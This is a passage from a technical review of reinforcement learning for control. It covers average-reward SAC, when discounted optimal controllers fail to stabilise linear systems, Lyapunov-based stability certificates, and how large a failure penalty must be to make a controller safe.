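RVI-SAC also beat ARO-DDPG on all six robots. Its main practical benefit is that it did well on Swimmer without a search for γ. SAC needed γ = 0.999 on Swimmer and did worse with that value on the other robots. In a separate test with 30 seeds, Adamczyk and colleagues also found that SAC could solve Swimmer after careful tuning but remained very sensitive to γ.

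The evidence that average reward is the better objective is weaker. Swimmer and HalfCheetah fit the theory best because nothing interrupts their runs, and RVI-SAC tied on one and lost on the other. Its advantage came from the four robots that can fall, where the automatic penalty also changed the reward. To separate the two effects, Hisaki and Ono gave SAC the same penalty scheme at $\gamma=0.99$. RVI-SAC still did better on all four robots, which suggests that the penalty only partly explains its advantage, but they did not try other values of $\gamma$ in this comparison.

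Adamczyk and colleagues developed another average-reward version of SAC and report that it achieved higher average reward than three earlier average-reward methods on standard robot simulations. Because all four methods maximize average reward, this is mainly evidence for the new algorithm rather than for dropping the discount.

### Rare failures under average reward

Hisaki and Ono set a target rate of one fall per thousand steps in their experiments. The algorithm only limits how often the robot falls, so a robot that meets the target may still fall about once in the length of a test run.

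Average reward alone sets no limit on failures. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and falls once in a million steps, with a penalty of 100 and a restart after each fall. Its average reward is 0.9999. A more careful robot that never falls but earns 0.99 per step scores lower, and would score higher only if the penalty for a fall exceeded 10,000.

Without restarts, average reward penalizes permanent failure severely, as with the machine that earns nothing after it breaks. But a machine that breaks with a probability of one in ten per step has the same average reward, 0, as one that breaks with a probability of one in a billion. If every available controller carries some risk, the objective does not favor the one that will last longer.

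Rojas and Lee (2025), in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that average reward is the mean of a distribution of rewards per step. Their algorithms estimate several quantiles of that distribution, which can reveal bad outcomes that the mean does not show. But with 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest marks roughly the worst 0.5% of steps, so a collision on one step in a million would not change any of them.

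## When the best discounted controller fails to stabilise the system

The controller with the lowest possible discounted cost can still let a machine drift ever further from its target, even when the engineers know the dynamics exactly and nothing in them is random. A target state is *asymptotically stable* under a controller if every run that starts near it stays near it and converges to it. Whether the best discounted controller makes the target asymptotically stable depends on the discount factor γ, the weights in the cost and the machine itself.

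### An optimum that runs away

Let $x$ be a machine's deviation from its target and $u$ the controller's input, with

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$$

and a cost of $x^2+u^2$ per step. Without any input, the deviation doubles at every step. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, used this system as an example. It is a small case of the *linear-quadratic problem*, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and input, and the cost is quadratic in both. The car that follows another at steady speed is a slightly larger case.

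The lowest discounted cost from $x$ is then $Px^2$ for some positive number $P$, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$Px^2=\min_u\big[x^2+u^2+\gamma P(2x+u)^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the best input and the next state:

$$u=-\frac{2\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}\,x,\qquad x_{t+1}=\frac{2}{1+\gamma P}\,x_t.$$

Putting this input back into the Bellman equation and dividing by $x^2$ leaves an equation for $P$ alone, which control engineers call a Riccati equation:

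$$P=1+\frac{4\gamma P}{1+\gamma P},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma P^2+(1-5\gamma)P-1=0.$$

The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier $2/(1+\gamma P)$ is below 1, which means $\gamma P>1$. At the boundary, $\gamma P=1$, so $P=1+4/2=3$ and $\gamma=1/3$.

| γ | $P$ | Multiplier per step | Deviation after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.73 | 246 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 0.72 | 0.037 |
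| 0.9 | 4.16 | 0.42 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.38 | 0.00007 |

At $\gamma=0.1$ the best controller lets the deviation grow without limit. The squared deviation triples at each step, but discounting cuts its weight to a tenth, so each discounted cost is only 0.30 times the one before and the total from $x=1$ is 1.53. Doing nothing would cost 1.67. Any linear controller that makes the deviation shrink costs more than 2.22, at least 45% above the optimum.

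Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, explain the general pattern with a change of variables. Multiply the state and the input at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t/2}$. The discounted cost of the real system then equals the undiscounted cost of a scaled system,

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\sqrt\gamma\,(2\hat x_t+\hat u_t),$$

and the best controller stabilises the scaled system. At $\gamma=0.1$ the scaled multiplier is $\sqrt{0.1}\times1.73\approx0.55$, which is comfortably stable. The real multiplier can be anything up to $1/\sqrt\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.99$ this limit is about 1.005, so a finite discounted cost still allows growth of almost 0.5% per step. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, that would be about 29% per second.

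### How large γ has to be

A threshold of 1/3 may look harmless, since most robot controllers use much larger discount factors. But the threshold moves with the machine and the cost. If the deviation grows by a factor $a>1$ per step without control and the cost is $qx^2+ru^2$, the same derivation shows that the best controller stabilises the system exactly when

$$\gamma>\frac{(a-1)\,r}{q+a(a-1)\,r}.$$

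Suppose a machine's deviation grows by 2% per step without control, so $a=1.02$. With equal penalties on deviation and effort, the best controller stabilises the machine for any $\gamma$ above about 0.02. If the designer makes the penalty on effort a thousand times as large as the penalty on deviation, perhaps to protect the motors, the threshold rises to 0.935. At $\gamma=0.9$ the best controller then only slows the growth to about 0.8% per step, which would be easy to overlook in a short test.

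For a one-variable system, the threshold for γ stays below $1/a$ however heavily the objective penalises the input, so an effective horizon longer than $a/(a-1)$ steps is always sufficient. For a deviation that grows 2% per step, this bound is 51 steps. It is roughly the time an uncontrolled deviation takes to grow by a factor of $e$. With more variables, stability can depend on γ in less intuitive ways.

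### When the controller causes the instability

De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example with two variables:

$$x_{t+1}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.97&0\\3.88&0.97\end{pmatrix}x_t+\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}u_t,$$

with a cost of $2x_1^2+3x_2^2+5u^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two components of the state. Without control this system is stable, because the matrix has eigenvalues of $\pm0.97$ and both are smaller than 1 in size. At $\gamma=0$ only the current cost matters, the input cannot reduce it, and the best controller does nothing. As γ rises, the loop stays stable up to 0.02, becomes unstable between 0.02 and 0.12, and is stable again above 0.12. Raising γ can therefore destroy stability before it restores it.

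Solving the problem at $\gamma=0.05$ shows how this happens. The best input is about $0.133x_1+0.017x_2$, and the closed loop becomes

$$x_{t+1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.705&0.034\\3.747&0.953\end{pmatrix}x_t.$$

In the uncontrolled system, $x_1$ affects $x_2$ but $x_2$ never affects $x_1$. The controller reads both variables and its input changes both, so each step now adds 0.034 times $x_2$ to $x_1$ and about 3.75 times $x_1$ to $x_2$. The diagonal entries of $-0.705$ and $0.953$ would give a stable system on their own, but this coupling makes one pattern of deviation grow by about 2.6% per step. A disturbance in $x_2$ takes two steps to reach $x_1$ and return, and at $\gamma=0.05$ the costs two steps ahead have a weight of only 0.0025.

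De Brusse and colleagues then looked for stabilising controllers with nearly the same cost as the optimal one. One of their methods picks a stabilising controller whose coefficients are close to the optimal ones. From the starting state they tested, its cost was less than 0.1% above the optimum at every γ, and 16 other starting states gave similar results. A second method, which minimises an upper bound on the cost, gave costs up to 30% above the optimum. They also modified policy iteration to start from a stabilising controller and move each update towards the usual improvement only as far as stability allows.

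The 0.1% figure means that an engineer who knows the matrices can impose stability as a separate requirement with little loss in score. But a stable and an unstable controller can have almost the same score, which makes them hard for a learning algorithm to distinguish when it has only noisy returns.

Discount factors as low as 0.05 are rare in practice, although the formula that Holme and colleagues used for the detonation engine gave 0.2 at the slowest decision rate. For linear systems, a γ close enough to 1 always gives a stable loop, provided that some controller can stabilise the system and that any persistent deviation shows up in the cost. It is harder to determine how close γ must be when the matrices are unknown.

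### Why the value function may fail as a proof

The standard way to prove stability without following every run is to find a *Lyapunov function*. This is a continuous function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step along every run. The optimal cost, which is minus the value function, looks like a natural candidate, because it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere when the cost is. Let $V(x)$ be this discounted cost and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$. Along a run of the best controller, the Bellman equation $V(x_t)=c_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})$ gives

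$$V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big[(1-\gamma)V(x_t)-c_t\Big].$$

Without discounting, the right-hand side is $-c_t$, so $V$ falls whenever the current cost is positive. With discounting, $(1-\gamma)V(x_t)$ is the weighted average of the current and all future costs, with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ from the section on the discount factor. So $V$ falls only when the current cost is above this average.

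Suppose a robot arm's cost includes position error and effort but not speed. When the arm swings through the target with its motors idle, the current cost is zero. The arm will overshoot, so the discounted average cost is positive and $V$ rises, even if the arm eventually settles.

Gaitsgory and colleagues found a simple condition that rules this out. Suppose that the total discounted cost from every state is at most $C$ times the smallest cost that any input could give at the current step. If

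$$C<\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

then $V$ shrinks at every step by at least the factor $(C-1)/(\gamma C)$, which is below 1, and the target is asymptotically stable. In other words, $C$ has to be smaller than the effective horizon. The proof needs a cost that grows with the distance from the target, whatever the input, and it works for nonlinear systems too.

Engineers can check this condition without solving the optimisation problem, because the cost of any known controller is an upper bound on the optimal cost. In the one-variable example, $u=-2x$ brings the deviation to zero in one step at a total cost of $5x^2$, and the current cost is always at least $x^2$. So $C=5$ is valid, and the condition guarantees stability for every γ above 0.8 without the need to solve a Riccati equation.

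More generally, suppose a known controller keeps the cost at step $t$ below $K\sigma^t$ times the smallest initial cost, where $K$ allows for a temporary rise and $\sigma<1$ is the rate of decay. Then $C=K/(1-\gamma\sigma)$ works, and the condition becomes

$$\gamma>\frac{K-1}{K-\sigma}.$$

If the cost can triple at first and then shrinks by 2% per step, the condition guarantees stability only for γ above 0.990. A common setting of 0.99 just misses this threshold, though the system might still be stable because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

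Gaitsgory and colleagues measured how conservative the condition is on a two-variable linear system. It certified stability for γ above 0.846, but the best controller was stable from 0.312. Comparing $V$ with the controller's actual current cost, instead of the smallest possible one, extended the certified range down to 0.334. Just below that value, $V$ rises by about 0.1% from one particular state, so it is not a Lyapunov function even though the loop is still stable.

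Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty that has less to do with the discount. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) points to rewards that are not smooth and can be arbitrarily large in either direction. The resulting value function may not be highest at the target, so reversing its sign is not enough to prove stability.

### Repairing the proof

One remedy is to add a term to the value function. For the robot arm, a term that rises with speed can offset the increase in $V$ as the arm passes the target. Postoyan and colleagues construct such a term for linear systems by solving matrix inequalities, which standard software can solve. They also obtain a value of γ above which the combined function always falls.

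On the one-variable system, their method certifies stability only for γ above 0.809, although the true threshold is 1/3. The gap arises because the method bounds the discounted cost by the larger undiscounted cost, $4.24x^2$, which makes the required γ equal to $4.24/5.24$. The extra term is not really the cause. With a single variable, $Px^2$ falls whenever the deviation shrinks, so the value function itself is a valid Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3.

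De Brusse and colleagues prove that for linear systems a suitable quadratic term exists if and only if the closed loop is stable. The term may be negative in some directions, which earlier methods did not allow. The test is exact, but finding the term requires the closed-loop matrix, and the eigenvalues of that matrix already determine whether the loop is stable.

Their other new condition is only sufficient but needs less information. It uses the matrix of the optimal cost, the cost weights and the effect of the input, and does not require the system's uncontrolled dynamics. For the one-variable system it reads

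$$\gamma^2P^2+1-(1-\gamma)P>0,$$

which holds exactly when γ is above 1/3. In their two-variable example it certifies stability from $\gamma=0.30$, compared with 0.97 for an older condition that requires the value function to fall at every step. In the range from 0.12 to 0.30, the loop is stable but neither condition detects it.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, relax the requirement that the function fall at every step. They require only that a weighted average over the next $M$ steps be lower than the current value:

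$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i\,V(x_{t+i})<V(x_t),\qquad \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\sigma_i\ge1,$$

where the weights $\sigma_i$ cannot be negative. With two steps and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, the sequence 10, 10.5, 5 passes, because $0.77\times10.5+0.23\times5\approx9.2$. The rise from 10 to 10.5 would violate the ordinary condition. Since the weights average at least 1, at least one of the next $M$ values must be lower than the current one. The controller must also respond smoothly enough that the state cannot stray arbitrarily far in between.

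For the one-variable system, allowing two steps lowers the certified bound from 0.809 to 0.623, and adding more steps brings it closer to 1/3. The closed loop is the same throughout, and only the proof improves. Across the three linear examples, the certified ranges compare as follows:

| System | Method of proof | Certifies stability from about | Actually stable from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | One step (Postoyan and colleagues) | 0.809 | 0.333 |
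| One variable | Two steps (Long and colleagues) | 0.623 | 0.333 |
| Two variables (Gaitsgory and colleagues) | Smallest possible current cost | 0.846 | 0.312 |
| Two variables (Gaitsgory and colleagues) | Actual current cost | 0.334 | 0.312 |
| Two variables (de Brusse and colleagues) | Older condition | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Two variables (de Brusse and colleagues) | New condition | 0.30 | 0.12 |

### Certificates for trained neural networks

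Long and colleagues applied the same idea to controllers trained with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model. They shifted each controller's learned value function to be zero at the target, then added a correction from a second neural network and a small multiple of the squared distance from the target. Another network set the weights $\sigma_i$ for each state. They trained the two new networks to reduce violations of the multi-step condition and kept the controller fixed.

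One task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The pendulum has to swing back and forth to build up speed, so it is hard to find a function that must fall at every step. With a window of 15 steps, the condition held in all 10,000 test states for each of the three controllers. The other task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart. With a window of 20 steps, the condition held in all 1,000,000 test states for SAC and TD-MPC. The PPO controller failed to stabilise the cart and pole from some starting states.

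These results are strong statistical evidence, but not proofs. If the test states are independent samples, 10,000 passes without a failure imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 states violate the condition. A Lyapunov argument requires that no state violate it, since a run that enters even a small bad region may stay there. Long and colleagues also exclude a small ball around the target, because trained controllers often settle close to the target instead of exactly on it. Even a perfect certificate of this kind would therefore show only that the machine reaches the ball.

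Long and colleagues did obtain formal proofs for a different group of controllers, which they trained jointly with Lyapunov functions. A verification program computed guaranteed bounds on the networks' outputs over whole regions of states instead of at sampled points. For a pendulum, the volume of the certified region grew from 42.9 with the ordinary one-step condition to 76.7 with two steps and 89.6 with three. For a path-tracking vehicle and a simplified drone, it grew by only about 10% from one step to three. Using more steps also made verification slower. The method has not yet been applied to systems as large as humanoid robots, and Long and colleagues say that formally verifying networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning is still computationally difficult.

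### Settling near the target

Trained controllers rarely settle exactly on the target, so a weaker property called *practical asymptotic stability* may be more realistic. A machine with this property behaves like a stable system until it reaches some neighbourhood of the target, and then stays there. For the car, this could mean a gap that ends up between 29 and 31 metres instead of converging to exactly 30. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2024) reports a proof that reinforcement learning algorithms typically guarantee only this weaker stability.

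Postoyan (2021) gives a precise condition on γ for controllers that come from value iteration. For any limit on how far from the target the machine may start, and any distance within which it must end up, there is a threshold $\gamma^*$ and a minimum number of sweeps. The controller achieves the goal for every γ between $\gamma^*$ and 1, provided value iteration runs for at least that many sweeps. A wider range of starts or a smaller final neighbourhood may need a larger γ, and the theorem does not guarantee that one fixed γ works for all of them.

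The most favourable recent result comes from de Priester and Sanfelice (2026), in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the ordinary discounted objective already leads to practical stability in deterministic systems with continuous actions. The changes many methods make to the learning algorithm to enforce stability are therefore often unnecessary for the finished controller, in their view. They treat the effect of discounting and the neural network's approximation error as bounded disturbances. A nearly optimal controller brings the system into a neighbourhood of the target, and this neighbourhood shrinks to nothing as the approximation error goes to zero and then γ goes to 1.

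This result is consistent with the earlier examples because it applies to $\gamma$ near 1 and a controller that is close to optimal. In the one-variable system, which is deterministic, the state leaves every neighbourhood of the target under the exactly optimal controller at $\gamma=0.1$, so no theorem of this kind can hold for every system at every $\gamma$.

A related theorem by Gaitsgory and colleagues makes it easier to see what an engineer would have to establish. It keeps their condition $C<1/(1-\gamma)$ and adds a limit on how much worse the controller's action may be than the best one, if the controller acts optimally afterwards. In each state, this loss may be at most $\delta V(x)$ or $\delta\varepsilon_0$, whichever is larger, where $\varepsilon_0$ sets the size of the final neighbourhood and

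$$0<\delta<\frac1C-(1-\gamma).$$

The system then ends up in the region where $V(x)\le(1+\delta)\varepsilon_0/\gamma$ and stays there.

In the one-variable system at $\gamma=0.9$, the constant $C$ is about 4.16, so $\delta$ can be anything below 0.14. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, the loss may be up to 10% of $V$ far from the target and up to 0.01 close to it, and the deviation ends up below 0.35. A value function accurate to within 0.005 in every state would be good enough, because it keeps the loss below 0.01 by the argument in the section on algorithms. An error floor a hundred times smaller would make the neighbourhood ten times smaller.

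For slower systems the requirement is much stricter. In the earlier case, where the cost may triple and then shrinks by 2% per step, $C$ is about 120 at $\gamma=0.995$, so $\delta$ must be below 0.0033. This means that outside the final neighbourhood, each action must lose less than 0.33% of the remaining cost. Even with $\gamma$ arbitrarily close to 1, the limit rises only to about 0.7%. A neural network may well achieve this on average, but the theorem requires it in every state.

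Some of these assumptions are easy to check. An engineer can tell from the formula whether the cost is zero only at the target and grows with distance, which is true of the car's cost but not of a reward for forward speed. The engineer can also use a known stabilising controller to get a value for $C$ and compare it with the effective horizon. Randomness is harder to deal with, because these theorems assume a deterministic system and the leading car brakes unpredictably. The controller's accuracy is harder still, because engineers can measure it only in sampled states, and only if they know the best action there. Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the car avoids hitting the one in front before it settles, which depends on whether it enters a failure set.

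### When the model is wrong

Engineers usually optimise a controller on a model and run it on a machine that behaves somewhat differently. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, prove that stability can survive this change. They allow the model's prediction error to grow in proportion to the size of the state and input, but it has to be zero at the target. Their cost is quadratic, with a penalty on every state variable and every input. For a controller that optimises over an infinite horizon, the loop is stable if

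$$B\kappa+B(1-\gamma)<1,$$

where $B$ limits the model's total undiscounted cost relative to the current cost of the deviation, much like $C$, and $\kappa$ rises with the model error. For a perfect model $\kappa=0$, and the condition is simply that the effective horizon exceeds $B$.

Discounting increases the term $B(1-\gamma)$, which leaves less margin for model error. But it also reduces $\kappa$, because a model error that grows over time has less effect on the total cost when later costs count for less. In an example with an inverted pendulum and ten decisions a second, $B$ is about 9.6, so setting $\gamma=0.95$ uses up 0.48 of the available margin of 1. Even so, $\kappa$ falls enough that the theorem allows a larger model error than it does without discounting.

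This compares two guarantees, and the real pendulum might tolerate much larger errors in both cases. The mismatch in the example was only about 1.5 parts in a million, because the "real" pendulum and its model were two numerical approximations of the same equations. Moldenhauer and colleagues estimated $B$ by simulating a grid of starting states, so the example illustrates the theorem but doesn't fully prove that its assumptions hold. A real robot with worn joints or an unknown load would have a far larger model error, which may not be zero at the target. If it isn't, the system can in general converge only to a neighbourhood of the target.

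### Rewards built from a Lyapunov function

The designer can also choose a cost that makes stability easier to prove. A *control Lyapunov function* $W$ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and in every state some input makes it fall by at least a fixed fraction. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the cost

$$c(x,u)=\beta W(x)+\rho\,\max\big(0,\;W(x')-(1-\lambda)W(x)\big),$$

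where $x'$ is the next state and $\beta$ and $\rho$ are positive weights. The second term is a penalty for reducing $W$ by less than the fraction λ. They prove that the best controller for this cost is exponentially stable near the target for every γ between 0 and 1.

The proof takes only a few steps. By assumption, some known controller reduces $W$ by at least the fraction λ at each step and never incurs the penalty. Its total cost is at most $\beta W(x)/(1-\gamma(1-\lambda))$, so the optimal cost $V$ cannot be higher than that. The current cost is at least $\beta W(x)$, and therefore at least $(1-\gamma(1-\lambda))V(x)$. The Bellman equation then gives

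$$V(x')=\frac{V(x)-c(x,u)}{\gamma}\le\frac{1-\big(1-\gamma(1-\lambda)\big)}{\gamma}\,V(x)=(1-\lambda)V(x).$$

The discount factor cancels, and $V$ falls by at least the fraction λ at every step. The result depends on there being no penalty for effort. In the one-variable example with $W=x^2$, the best controller would use $u=-2x$ and reach the target in one step at any γ.

Practical rewards do penalise effort, and Olkin and colleagues show that the requirement on γ then returns. Let $s$ be the smallest state cost per unit of $W$, divided by the largest combined cost of state and effort per unit of $W$ under the known controller. Their condition is equivalent to

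$$\gamma>\frac{1-s}{1-s(1-\lambda)}.$$

With $\lambda=0.05$, the required γ is about 0.69 for $s=0.9$, 0.95 for $s=0.5$ and 0.988 for $s=0.2$. A heavier effort penalty therefore needs a longer horizon, as in the example with 2% growth. The usual bounded reward also flattens out far from the target, so $s$ falls as the region of starting states grows.

*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) takes a similar approach to a related property, in which runs from different starting states converge towards each other. It builds the reward from a measure of distance that shrinks under at least one available controller, and proves that the best controller makes runs converge in this way. γ again affects the trade-off between long-term performance and the rate of convergence.

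Olkin and colleagues tested their rewards with PPO. They simulated a mass moving along a line from 2000 sampled starting states, and every run stayed within the theoretical bound on the deviation. They also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to follow a precomputed walking pattern. The robot converged to a steady gait from a standstill.

These methods require substantial prior knowledge. Whoever writes the reward must already have a control Lyapunov function, which implies that a stabilising controller exists. For the humanoid, the designers needed a dynamically feasible gait before training began. Reinforcement learning can still improve on the known controller, because the reward does not require copying that controller's actions.

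The theorem also assumes the exact best controller, which PPO is not guaranteed to find. If the trained controller's actions stay within a fixed distance of the best ones and the closed loop is smooth enough, the deviation ends up within a range that depends on that distance. Olkin and colleagues did not analyse the random actions PPO uses in training, the limits of the neural network or the effect of the decision rate. The theorem also does not cover the humanoid, because its motion changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground and it converges to a repeating gait, whereas the proof covers convergence to a single state.

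## What a penalty for failure can secure

A controller can bring a machine to its target and still wreck it on the way. The usual remedy is to define a *failure set* of states that the machine must never enter, and to subtract a penalty from the reward when a run enters one. For the car, these are all the states with a gap of zero or less. Engineers often guess the size of the penalty. In a deterministic system, a large enough penalty can rule out every avoidable failure, but when chance affects the outcome, a penalty may only make failures rarer.

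### A fast controller and a careful one

Suppose a careful controller earns 0.9 per step and never fails. A fast one earns 1 per step but fails with probability $p=0.0001$ at each step. A failure ends the run and incurs a penalty $C$ on the next step. At $\gamma=0.99$ the careful controller's value is $0.9/0.01=90$. The fast controller's value satisfies

$$V=1+\gamma\big[(1-p)V-pC\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{1-\gamma pC}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

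Without a penalty, the fast controller's value is about 99, which is higher than the careful controller's. A penalty of 500, which is 500 times the reward for a single step, lowers it only to about 94. The careful controller has the higher value only if the penalty $C$ exceeds about 920.

The fast controller is nevertheless certain to fail eventually. It lasts 10,000 steps on average, or just over three minutes at 50 decisions a second. The effective horizon is 100 steps, and the chance of failing within that time is about 1%, so the eventual failure has little effect on the return.

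If the careful controller earns $c$ per step, the penalty has to satisfy

$$C>\frac{1-c}{\gamma p}-\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the extra reward from driving fast, divided by the discounted chance of failure. The second is the value of careful driving, which the machine loses when its run ends.

| γ | Chance of failure per step | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1100 |
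| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | about 920 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| 0.99 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 101,000 |

Rarer failures need larger penalties, because a penalty affects the expected return only in proportion to the probability of failure. To set the penalty, the designer therefore has to know how often the fast controller would fail, which is hard to measure if it fails once in a million steps.

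If the controller can vary its speed continuously, there may be no finite penalty large enough to rule out failure. Suppose it can choose any speed $v$ between 0 and 1, earns $0.9+0.1v$ per step, and fails with probability $0.0001v^2$. The extra reward is proportional to $v$ and the risk to $v^2$, so for any finite penalty, the best speed is above zero and failure remains possible. With a penalty of $C=10{,}000$, the best speed is about 0.05, and the machine fails about once in four million steps. A penalty ten times as large makes failures about a hundred times rarer.

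### How delay shrinks a penalty

In these examples the penalty arrives one step after the failure, but the mistake that makes a failure inevitable often happens much earlier. At $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its weight, so a penalty of 100,000 counts as about 660 at the moment of the mistake. The car that did not brake at $\gamma=0.8$ is a more extreme case. Its crash was about 62 steps away and the penalty was 50,000. Braking would have scored higher than driving on only if the penalty had been more than 300 million.

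Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out a penalty that allows for the delay. They consider deterministic systems with rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, in which a failed machine receives $-C$ at every later step. Let $H$ be the largest possible number of steps between an action that makes failure inevitable and the failure itself. After such an action, the machine can at best collect $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ forever. A machine that stays safe collects at least $r_{\min}$ at every step. Multiplying both returns by $1-\gamma$ turns them into weighted averages, and the safe choice is better whenever

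$$(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max}-\gamma^H C<r_{\min},\qquad\text{or}\qquad C>\frac{(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}.$$

Receiving $-C$ at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, that penalty must exceed about 11 for $H=10$, 173 for $H=100$ and 15,000 for $H=500$.

A version of SAC that learns a model of the robot and looks 10 steps ahead was trained with this penalty. In four simulated tasks, such as running without falling over, it earned about as much reward as several safe-learning methods that use no model, and it failed far less often, though it still failed sometimes. The proof for a learned model requires a set of predictions that always includes the true next state, and a value that assumes the worst prediction in the set. The working algorithm used the average prediction instead, because assuming the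 worst made it too cautious.

### The viability kernel

As the car's specification showed, no controller can prevent a crash from every starting state. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some controller can avoid the failure set forever. If the leading car holds its speed and the follower can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the follower needs $v^2/16$ metres to match the leader's speed when it is closing at $v$ metres per second. The kernel contains every state in which the gap is larger than that, and every state in which the gap is positive and not shrinking.

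Outside the kernel, failure is inevitable but may not be immediate. A car that starts to brake slightly too late will hit the car in front, though for another two seconds the gap may still be positive and the closing speed falling. The decisive mistake is the action that takes the car out of the kernel, but the controller receives the penalty only on impact.

A controller is *safe* if it avoids failure from every state in the kernel. The designer presumably wants the safe controller with the highest return. An ordinary learning algorithm can't search the set of safe controllers directly, because it isn't given that set. It can only maximise a reward that includes a penalty for failure.

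### When a finite penalty is enough

For deterministic systems, the two problems can have the same solutions. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for bounded rewards when every run outside the kernel fails within $T$ steps. Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold $p^*$ such that, for every penalty above it, every controller that is optimal for the penalised reward is safe and has the highest return of all safe controllers.

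Larger penalties don't make the optimal controller overcautious. Once it avoids failure from every state in the kernel, it never incurs the penalty there, so raising the penalty further doesn't change its behavior in those states. This differs from the example with a continuous choice of speed, where each increase in $C$ made the machine slower.

The proof compares the best run that leaves the kernel with the worst value that a safe controller might have to accept. A sufficient threshold is

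$$p^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward available outside the kernel, so the first term is the most reward that a machine can collect before it fails, once it can no longer avoid failure. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for any action that leads out of the kernel or is taken outside it, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the machine inside. $V_{\min}$ is the best safe controller's lowest value over all states in the kernel. The factor $1/\gamma^T$ offsets the discounting of the penalty due to its delay.

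Suppose the car whose only running penalty is the square of its acceleration can accelerate or brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, and its closing speed never exceeds 20 metres per second. Then $T$ is about 125 steps, $R_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the difference between $R_{\text{leave}}$ and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is 64, and $V_{\min}$ is about $-4600$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the formula gives a threshold of about 16,000, so the crash penalty of 50,000 is enough to make the best controller brake in time. At $\gamma=0.8$ the formula gives about $5\times10^{14}$. This is only an upper bound on the penalty needed, but we already know that 50,000 is too little.

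The reward matters as much as the delay. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that adjusts its altitude with a small thruster. It fails if it falls too low or drifts out of radio range, and they used value iteration with $\gamma=0.6$ on a grid of about 120,000 states:

| Reward | Penalty used for a safe controller |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | any positive penalty |
| 1 at the target state, 0 elsewhere | any positive penalty |
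| 1 whenever the altitude is near the target, at any speed | 111 |
| Negative for high speed and for using the thruster | 136 |

In the third case, a satellite that passes through the target altitude too fast to stop still collects rewards there before it fails. At $\gamma=0.6$, a penalty ten steps away keeps only 0.6% of its weight, so a penalty of 1 then barely offsets a reward of 1 now. In the fourth case, the manoeuvres that would save the satellite are themselves penalised, so it may lose less by failing.

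A designer can lower the threshold by moving rewards out of doomed states or by penalising an earlier sign of failure. For example, penalising the car as soon as the gap is shorter than its braking distance would remove the two-second delay, but this requires some knowledge of the brakes. In the row with zero reward, the value is zero at every state in the kernel and negative everywhere else, so solving this simple problem reveals the kernel.

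### A longer horizon does not always help

A larger γ weakens the discount on a late penalty, but it also gives more weight to the cost of staying safe. Massiani and colleagues show both effects with a robot on a shelf. The robot receives $-1$ per second while it is on the shelf and 0 once it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it earns 1 per second while it falls, and then hits the floor and incurs the penalty $p$. With a drive of five seconds to the far end and a fall of one second, the robot at the edge stays on the shelf if

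$$p>\tau\big(2-e^{-5/\tau}\big)e^{1/\tau}-\tau,$$

where τ is the time constant of the discount, in seconds. The required penalty is about 4400 at $\tau=0.1$ and 4.4 at $\tau=1$. It reaches its lowest value, about 4.2, near $\tau=1.5$, and then rises slowly towards 6. Six is the undiscounted difference between earning 1 during the fall and losing 5 on the drive.

This example rewards the robot for falling, which is plainly a bad design. A more sensible reward might need no penalty. But rewards that misrepresent the task are common, and the penalty must then be large enough to outweigh the mistaken reward even after being discounted for delay.

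### Where the theorem stops

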